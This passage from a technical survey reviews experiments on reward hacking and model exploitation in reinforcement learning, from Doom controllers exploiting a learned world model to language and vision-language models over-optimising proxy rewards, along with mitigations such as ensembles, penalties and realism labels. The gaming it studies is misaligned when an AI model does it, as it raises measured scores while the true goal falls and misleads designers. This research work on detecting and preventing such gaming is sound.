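The evidence that this matters in large networks is less direct. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) added a penalty that discourages the network from contradicting the choices assumed in its earlier targets. The penalty improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and they conclude that delusion occurs in practice. But it might also help for other reasons, such as making training more stable, so the scores alone don't establish the cause. They also note that the problem may not arise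 in methods that adjust the policy directly. *PC-PG* (2020) gives such a method and an example where it provably comes close to the return of a safe option, even though the method's description of the environment is only partly accurate. No comparable guarantee is known for bootstrapping methods in that example.

### Critic error and reward hacking

A policy can exploit a critic's overestimates, but this usually isn't reward hacking, because the measured reward needn't rise. When DDPG's passive learner failed on Hopper, its value estimates diverged, but anyone who ran the policy could see that the returns were poor. Designers who log the rewards received will notice such a failure. They can also compare the estimates with the largest possible return. Thrun and Schwartz, for example, got estimates of 10 in a task where the return could not exceed 1.

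Designers lose this warning if they have only the critic's estimates. In offline learning, they can't measure a new policy's return until they run it. If they choose between policies by estimated value, the critic's estimate becomes the measured score, and raising it while the true return falls is effectively reward hacking. A similar problem arises when a world model simulates only a few steps and a critic estimates the return from there.

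A faulty reward is harder to notice than an error in the critic, because new experience corrects the critic's estimates only toward the learned reward. If the delivery robot spends a week only taking photographs, the critic's estimate for that policy will fall from 1.4 to the 0.95 that the learned reward assigns, and it will stay there even if customers haven't received their parcels.

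## Experiments on errors in learned world models

A learned world model adds errors that new experience may not reveal, because a learner that practises inside the model gets experience that repeats the model's mistakes. Only a trial in the real environment shows whether a high return in the model is genuine.

### A learned copy of a shooting game

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a game based on Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the game counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs exceeds 750.

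Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Its predictions are probability distributions with several peaks, which can cover both a monster firing and a monster waiting, and the program draws the next frame at random from the distribution. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in the game simulated by the world model.

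In early runs, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from firing, and when a fireball did start to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished.

The controller was a linear function with 1,088 weights, so a policy class doesn't have to be large to contain an exploit. But its inputs included the world model's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and think it helped the controller find ways to manipulate the imagined game. The range of behaviours a policy class allows depends on the policy's inputs as well as its number of weights.

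To make such tricks less reliable, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's draws are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each setting on 100 runs of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
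| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the program almost never draws the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms. Nearly every policy then gets a perfect score, so the scores can't guide the search. The gap in that row is therefore better evidence of a useless model than of a policy that sought out the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210, but the difference of 17 steps is small compared with the spread between runs (standard deviations of 58 and 108), so chance could explain it. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation, although Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often they occurred.

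At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. It also beat the top public leaderboard score of 820, so training in imagination can work well. The extra randomness had made the imagined game harder than the real one. Fireballs took less predictable paths, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less.

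Designers can't choose the temperature from imagined scores, which are highest at 0.10, the setting with the worst real score. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting, 1.15, by testing controllers in the real game. For harder tasks, they recommend alternating between training the controller in the world model and collecting new data from the real game. The new controller plays the real game, the recordings go into the training data, and the world model learns from them before the controller trains again.

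### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Designers can also reduce how much a policy gains from exploiting one model's mistake by training several models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained policies in such an *ensemble*, using a randomly chosen model to predict each simulated step.

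In the delivery example, a single faulty model predicts that policy C drives through the wall and delivers the parcel, which gives C an estimated return of 0.9, compared with 0.72 for A. If only three of five models predict this and the other two predict "stuck", the estimate for C falls to 0.54 and the learner picks A. The ensemble doesn't help if all five models make the same mistake, which can easily happen when they learn from the same data. Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one.

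*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that limits how far errors can build up. MBPO picks a state from the real data, runs the world model from there for a few steps under the current policy, and adds the results to the training data. Each run is called a *branched rollout*. By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step still has at least 95% of it in the right place after five steps, but perhaps only 37% after a hundred. But with short rollouts, the learner gives up the model's long-range predictions and relies more on a critic. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, the critic accounts for 95% of the total weight on future rewards.

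In offline learning, no new experience corrects the model, so two methods from 2020 keep the policy away from places where the ensemble disagrees. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) replaces each imagined reward r̂ with

r̂ − λu

where u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues) ends the rollout when disagreement passes a threshold. For policy D, which the model places inside the wall, a penalty of more than 0.58 would bring the estimate of 1.3 below A's 0.72. But an excellent route that the robot has rarely tried would get a similar penalty, and MOReL's learner would never see what lies beyond the threshold.

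*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to expert performance. MOPO beat plain imitation on all twelve datasets and beat CQL, the conservative method described earlier, on ten. On mixed-quality records for Hopper, MOPO scored 103.5, CQL 86.3 and imitation 16.6. On another Hopper dataset, which combined expert and mediocre records, CQL beat MOPO by 96.9 to 81.6. COMBO, a later method that lowers value estimates outside the data without measuring disagreement, scored 111.1 on that dataset but only 55.1 on mixed HalfCheetah records, where MOPO scored 72.1.

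Sims and colleagues tested short rollouts in a learned model, without a penalty, on Walker2d. The procedure performed poorly, and the critic's estimates grew exponentially. Researchers had generally blamed such failures on errors in the learned dynamics.

### Failure with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the learned dynamics with the simulator, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties fall to zero. The score of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on one Walker2d dataset, when it should have risen if errors in the dynamics had caused the failures. MOPO also got worse on that dataset as Sims and colleagues gradually shifted the learned model's predictions towards the truth.

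Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the states where short rollouts end. Suppose the real data contain only position 0 of a long corridor, a robot moves at most one position per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. The robot can reach position 3 only on the last step, so the training data contain moves into position 3 but none out of it. The critic's value for position 3 feeds into the target for position 2, but no update corrects the value for position 3. They call such a state *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy can reach it on the final step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

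If the critic were a table, the value of position 3 would stay at its initial value. In a neural network, positions 2 and 3 share weights. Suppose that raising the value of position 2 by 1 also raises the value of position 3 by 1.2. With γ = 0.9, the target for position 2 then rises by 1.08, so any increase grows by 8% with each round of updates, and the policy learns to head for position 3. Because the dynamics are exactly right, this runaway growth comes entirely from the critic. It closely resembles the extrapolation error described earlier, except that the critic lacks data about states instead of actions.

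Sims and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a task where a point moves around a plane. An episode lasted 30 steps, but each training rollout covered only 10. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places it had no data on, and after about 160 rounds it was going to edge-of-reach states regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values at only those states, 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

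In real tasks nobody knows the correct values, so the RAVL method trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate in each target, extending TD3's lower-of-two rule. In the plane task, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so the rule lowered the estimates most where they needed lowering. RAVL has no penalty for uncertain dynamics. The table compares it with MOBILE on nine datasets, and each score is the average of six training runs.

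| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
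| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. That fits the five datasets where MOBILE's score fell below 20, but the score hardly changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. They also argue that the results apply to every method of this kind, because all of them reduce to the same procedure without their penalties.

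### How much earlier evidence this changes

Replacing the learned dynamics with a perfect model removed both the model's errors and the penalty for uncertain dynamics. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect model isn't enough to prevent failure, but not that the learned model's errors were harmless. RAVL's results with learned dynamics are better evidence about whether those errors did harm. Without any such penalty, RAVL came within 7 points of MOBILE or beat it on eight of the nine datasets, and fell 16 points short on the other.

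Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards that the learner collected in the learned model, which stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. With γ = 0.99, such rewards can't add up to more than 1,000, whereas they estimate that explaining the critic's values would take rewards of around 100 million. Inflated rewards therefore can't have caused the explosion. The learner could still have exploited the model to some extent, because a robot that stays upright in the model but falls over in reality collects imagined rewards of an ordinary size.

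Sims and colleagues then asked why the older penalties had worked. Disagreement between world models correlated with disagreement between critics, probably because both grow with distance from the real data. They conclude that the penalties had been suppressing edge-of-reach states by accident. But the correlation also means that RAVL may suppress some dynamics errors by accident. They accept that the world models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that tasks with worse models may need protection against both dynamics errors and edge-of-reach states.

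Because of these findings, when an offline method combines short rollouts with a critic, an improved score after adding an uncertainty penalty no longer shows that the policy had been exploiting errors in the learned dynamics. The findings don't affect the Doom experiment, because Ha and Schmidhuber used no critic. They scored each controller by how long it survived in the imagined game, so errors in value estimates at the ends of rollouts could not arise. The problem may also be milder when a learner keeps acting in the real environment, since it may later visit the states at the edge and correct their values. However, Sims and colleagues cite earlier work that found overestimation from imagined states in that setting too.

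### Training the reward on imagined states

Talvitie's experiments with Shooter, the game with the malformed explosions, tested the claim that a reward function can be correct on every real state and still mislead a planner that uses a flawed model. These experiments did not use a learned critic either.

The theorem behind the claim compares two runs. Start the real game and the model in the same state and give both the same actions. At each step, compare the reward from the real game with the reward that the learned function gives to the model's state. If s is the real state and z the model's state, the average error in the estimated values is at most

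Σ γ^(t−1) E| R(s, a) − R̂(z, a) |

where the sum runs over the steps t of the rollout and E denotes an average. Talvitie calls this the *hallucinated reward error*. The proof rests on the fact that the difference between two averages can't exceed the average size of the difference. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the rollouts choose actions without looking at the state. Otherwise the two runs could take different actions as soon as their states differed.

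The more usual bound adds the reward error on real states to a dynamics term that counts every wrong state as the worst possible error. A malformed explosion therefore adds the same amount to that bound whatever reward it receives, but it adds nothing to Talvitie's bound if the reward function gives it the same reward as the real hit. A model could predict entirely wrong pictures and still have no hallucinated reward error, as long as the rewards matched. Small value errors can still cause large losses, because the loss from planning can be up to 4/(1 − γ) times the value error, or 40 times with γ = 0.9, even before counting the planner's own mistakes.

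The planner simulated each available action 50 times, following it with random moves up to a depth of 20 steps. It then chose the action with the best average return. Talvitie compared three reward functions. The first was written by hand, recognised proper explosions and was correct on every real state. The second learned from real states only. The third learned from states generated by the model, each paired with the reward that the real game gave at the same moment. The dynamics model learned either from real states only or from both real states and its own imagined states, with the real next state as the target.

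When the dynamics model's input covered a large enough patch of pixels to predict everything, planning with a model trained on real states worked about as well as planning with a perfect one. In another version, the bullseyes moved from side to side in a way the model couldn't predict, and dynamics trained on real states failed badly because small errors soon ruined the rest of the rollout. Training the reward model on imagined states made the planner do better than random play, and training the dynamics model on them as well helped much more.

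The effect of the reward was clearest when Talvitie shrank the patch so that the model could never generate an explosion correctly. Even with dynamics trained on imagined states, the planner failed with the hand-written reward and did poorly with the reward learned from real states. With the reward learned from imagined states, it did about as well as with a perfect model. Each comparison averaged 50 trials.

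The same training should also correct some rewards that are too high, such as the one for being inside the wall in the delivery example. But it couldn't fix policy C, because the model's false deliveries would pair the image of a delivery with a reward of 0, while A's real deliveries would pair the same image with a reward of 1, and no reward function can match both.

The method also needs the real environment to run alongside the model, restart from chosen states and return the true reward, which rules out offline learning. In the experiments, Talvitie chose many of the starting states by following the optimal policy, which designers wouldn't normally have.

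### Correcting the dynamics with judgements of realism

Talvitie's method fits the reward to a faulty model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct the model itself without collecting more real experience. They argue that people can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, even if they couldn't operate the robot.

A labeller compares two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the world model to make the preferred transition more likely. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p and q, it predicts that the labeller will choose the first with probability

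p / (p + q)

If the model gives "stuck" a probability of 0.4 and "through the wall" a probability of 0.6, its predicted chance that the labeller prefers "stuck" is 0.4, and each label in favour of "stuck" raises that chance. The labeller has to judge realism, not success. A robot that cuts through a wall may finish a maze in three steps instead of seven, so a labeller who judged success might prefer the impossible route and make the exploitation worse.

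Learning the dynamics from such labels alone takes a very large number of them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared models trained on a million labels with models trained on 1,000 real transitions in small puzzle games. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the average prediction errors were similar, at 0.0181 and 0.0198. The labels gave a much lower error in a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, 0.01 against 0.66, but hardly any improvement in the number game 2048.

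RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting from an ensemble already trained on real data and choosing questions mainly about states where its members disagree. After each round of labels, it measures the disagreement again and chooses new questions. The next table shows prediction errors after 100,000 labels, with questions about randomly chosen states for comparison.

| Environment | Before labels | Random questions | RENEW |
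|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tile, 3×3 | 1.320 | 0.419 | 0.207 |
| Sliding tile, 5×5 | 3.966 | 1.819 | 1.689 |
| Sokoban | 0.0377 | 0.0428 | 0.0257 |
| Maze, 5×5 | 0.0233 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| Maze, 10×10 | 0.0060 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In Sokoban, asking random questions made the model worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on inaccurate imagined transitions had overwritten some correct predictions. In a further test on mazes, they used only 1,600 labels and measured the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly.

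| Maze size | Before labels | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW did best at every maze size, although its 95% confidence intervals overlap those for random questions at the two largest sizes. The labels came from a program that compared each imagined transition with the true one and never made a mistake. Human labels would be noisier, and people would miss subtle errors.

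The main experiments measure prediction error and disagreement, but they don't train a policy in the repaired model, so they don't show whether exploitation fell. Exploitation may not fall in proportion to the number of errors. If a maze had 400 possible transitions, an accuracy of 97.2% would leave about 11 wrong, and a policy might need only one of them, such as a false gap in a wall, to exploit the model. RENEW also relies on disagreement between ensemble members to find errors, so it would rarely query a mistake that they all shared.

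### Replanning after every step

Designers can also leave the model's errors in place and limit how long the learner acts on them. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents a planner that does this. At each real step, a policy proposes a few short sequences of actions. The planner adjusts each sequence in the direction that raises its predicted return, carries out only the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again.

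Spieler and Behnke looked for model exploitation by comparing predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum must swing the pendulum upright. Their planner looked 15 steps ahead using a world model from Dreamer, a forerunner of DreamerV3. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the planning horizon is short and replanning compensates for some errors.

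This evidence is limited because it covers one task with a single motor command. The planner also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on the task, so it had not found behaviour that scored well by the true reward. A stronger optimiser might find errors that this one missed.

In tests with a different world model, looking further ahead or adjusting the actions more times sometimes lowered the real score. Spieler and Behnke suspect that the model becomes inaccurate beyond the horizon it was trained on. Exploitation would produce the same pattern, but they did not compare predicted and actual returns in these tests.

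Replanning stops small errors from accumulating, because each new plan starts from the real state, but it doesn't correct the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the delivery robot can drive through a certain wall, it will predict the same thing from the same position at the next step, and the robot will keep pushing. The plan won't change until someone retrains the model on those failed attempts.

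The planner's objective usually also includes a penalty for disagreement between critics, although the Acrobot check left it out. On Dog Run, a harder task with 38 motor commands, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns (rank correlation −0.80). Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the critics' actual error (0.46), so the penalty will miss some errors and apply to some accurate estimates. Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to the planners of two existing systems, with widely varying effects. BMPC's score on a balancing task rose from 489 to 778, while TD-MPC2's score on a reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

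## Experiments on imperfect rewards and more capable policies

In the delivery example, the robot's true return fell as its policy class grew, although the errors in the estimates stayed the same. Experimenters can test whether real learners behave this way by keeping the measured reward fixed, making the learner more capable and recording the true reward. Research of this kind usually builds on the experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022).

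### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each learner on a proxy, then scored it by a true reward that training never used. They mainly varied the size of the learners' networks, changing the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

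| Task | Fault in the proxy | Larger networks lowered the true reward | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too small a penalty for illness | no | no |
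| Epidemic | no political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | an added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of treatment cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the learner's behaviour usually changed at the same point. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks merged the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the people on the ramp had much longer commutes.

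In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it put strict rules in place when the public saw few signs of illness. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The savings from avoiding one visit would therefore cover about 4,200 extra units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall.

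Whether the insulin result counts as hacking depends on whose goal is the true one. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be that of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same task but treats health as the true reward and cost as the faulty proxy.

More capable learners can also score higher on both rewards. When the reward in Riverraid penalised shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points. But some learners found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could neither crash nor shoot.

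Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities, each in one task:

- **Training time.** With a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Network size had shown no such harm for a proxy with this fault.
- **Action resolution.** Letting the cars choose their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy roughly constant.
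- **Observation quality.** More testing for infection gave the epidemic planner better information. The proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

In the last two tests the measured reward didn't rise, so they don't meet the strict definition of reward hacking, but they show that policies with quite different true returns can receive the same proxy reward.

### What the design isolates

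The proxy and the simulator stay fixed as the networks grow, so any change in the true reward must come from the learner. The design doesn't show which part of the learner causes the change, because Pan and colleagues always made the policy and critic networks the same size. A sudden drop in the true reward also doesn't mean that the harmful policy had just entered the policy class. Stopping a car takes very little computation, so the smaller networks could presumably have represented that policy too, but training didn't lead them to it.

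Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be faulty, so the count of five in nine doesn't show how often proxies fail in practice. How well a proxy tracks the true reward is a better guide to whether it will fail. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy. They found no hacking in highly correlated pairs and the most hacking in negatively correlated pairs, but some hacking also occurred when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies at the start of training, so a designer who checks it before training will tend to overrate the proxy.

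### A gold-standard reward for language models

Measuring the true reward of a language model would require a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They used this *gold* model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

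Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the policy it started from. The score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. For best-of-n selection, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). The improvement is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the improvement is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

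Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 draws per question (about 6 nats), then used it to predict the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The form still fit over this wider range. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be exactly right near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them, and β fell as they grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't change the gold score, whereas four times as much data raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

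Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the average gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

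The gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any difference between its scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may make some of the same mistakes, which would make the proxies look more accurate than they would if judged against human preferences.

### Did the larger policy over-optimise more?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model exploited the same faulty reward about as much as a smaller one, which is not what we would expect if broader policy classes lead to more exploitation. They compared policies with 1.2B and 6B weights, both trained on a proxy with 12M weights. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results were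 similar with a 3B proxy.

Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise sooner. Their finding counts against a simple rule that more weights mean more hacking, but it is weak evidence about policy classes. They tested only two sizes, and even the smaller model can produce a vast range of texts, so the extra weights may not have added any behaviour relevant to the proxy. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence also excludes the harm a more capable learner could do by moving further from the initial policy, although here the larger policy had moved less after the same number of training steps.

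### Vision-language models from 2B to 32B

A wider range of sizes appears in Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models from the Qwen3-VL family to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards:

- The *outcome-only* reward checks the form of the answer and strongly favours refusals.
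- The *answer-aware* reward also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
- The *evidence-aware* reward adds a keyword check for things visible in the image and a penalty for invented ones.

A 235B model from the same family judged the answers after training. The table gives the percentage of answers it classified as reward hacking, on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
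|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Hacking decreased as model size increased under every reward, the opposite of the trend in Pan and colleagues' five cases. However, it did not disappear, and under the outcome-only reward it was almost the same at 32B as at 8B. Under that reward, the 32B model's answers were worse than its answers before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. On the judge's ten-point scale, average quality fell by 0.98 points at 2B and by 0.64 at 32B.

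With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the 32B model's answers got worse. Hacking was also more common on questions near the border between harmless and risky, rising from 11.9% to 15.8% for the 32B model.

The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware one at every size, apparently because a model can mention the right objects without using the image. Yao and colleagues contrast this with a chart-reading task, where a vision-language model checked the evidence and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that such a reward helps only if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the checker.

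The multimodal results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' partly because Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a larger network mainly meant better optimisation of the proxy. A larger vision-language model starts with more knowledge and better answers, and training may not need to change it as much. The multimodal results therefore mix the effects of a broader policy class and a better starting policy.

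The trend also depends on the training algorithm. In a stress test on the three smaller models, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response. The algorithms differ in how strongly they reinforce an answer that scores better than other answers to the same question.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate in the stress test |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes |
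| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

Suppose one of eight sampled answers contains the phrase. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, so that answer gets an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the average of all eight and divides by their standard deviation, which gives about 2.6. Yao and colleagues suggest that this division slows the spread of the exploit, though they don't test this separately. With RLOO, larger models did more damage, and the share of harmless questions whose answers got worse rose from 79.5% at 2B to 86.1% at 8B.

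Yao and colleagues also conclude that training creates new failures, because hacking was often more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. This shows that the reward favoured hacking, but it doesn't show whether the model's earlier answers to the same questions were already bad. The drop in average quality under the outcome-only reward is stronger evidence. All these figures come from one model family and one automatic judge, which may be biased.

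### A shortcut that appears suddenly

The sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' experiments came with increasing network size, but behaviour can change just as abruptly while a single model is being trained. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8B model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos and recorded how often its answer stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers was between 75% and 78% for about the first 16 training steps. It then jumped to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps in both runs that Xu compared.

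Xu interprets this as the model no longer watching the video. The high initial share suggests that it may also be because many of the questions don't depend on frame order. It is unclear whether the true reward fell, because this model had the highest accuracy in the study, at 82%.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The accuracy figures and the rate at which the penalty's condition applied show what happened to the answers:

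| Penalty λ | Correct, unchanged by shuffling | Correct, changed by shuffling | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 45% |

The strongest penalty cut correct answers that survived shuffling the frames by 40 points. Only 13 of those points became correct answers that depended on frame order, and the other 27 became wrong answers. The reward may explain this. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 before the penalty, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. With λ = 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0, which is less than a wrong answer in the right format earns. Xu argues instead that the penalty removed accuracy that the shortcut had inflated.

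The timing of the penalty also mattered. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when Xu introduced the penalty before the jump and trained for 50 more steps, but stayed between 78% and 88% when Xu introduced it after the shortcut was established. Xu used only one run for each starting point, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Gao and colleagues tested the usual penalty on KL divergence at several strengths, using policy and reward models with 1.2B parameters. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. A policy with a strong penalty stopped moving away from its starting point earlier, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

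Distance from a trusted policy also does not reliably reveal a harmful one. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average distance between the two policies' actions scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% or 59.5% on the epidemic task, depending on how distance was measured. Another detector, based on the range of distances within a run, scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task.

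Laidlaw and colleagues proposed instead penalising differences in visit counts between the learner and a reference policy. Two later papers test this approach. One, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applies the best of their penalties to versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and to a small tomato-watering game. The paper's own repair method got a higher true return than the penalty did. The reference policies were weak, mostly trained to imitate a few demonstrations, so a learner held close to them had little room to improve.

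*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports the other test, which checked whether any strength of penalty could make a learner prefer the best policy by the true reward to both the reference policy and a hacking policy. Suppose the reference policy has a measured return of 10, the best policy has a measured return of 20 at a distance of 1 from it, and the hacking policy has 200 at a distance of 3. The penalty per unit of distance must be below 10 for the learner to prefer the best policy to the reference policy, but above 90 for it to prefer the best policy to the hacking policy, so no penalty meets both conditions.

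Opryshko and colleagues repeated this check with ten sets of trained policies in each of four small grid games, using two divergences and two ways of deriving policies from learned values. Even in the most favourable variant for each game, a suitable penalty existed for 100% of the sets in one game, 60% in another, 30% in the third and none in the fourth. The check compares only three policies and doesn't train a learner with the penalty. A penalty of intermediate strength might still produce a policy that improves on the reference without matching the best one.

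### Discounting uncertain rewards

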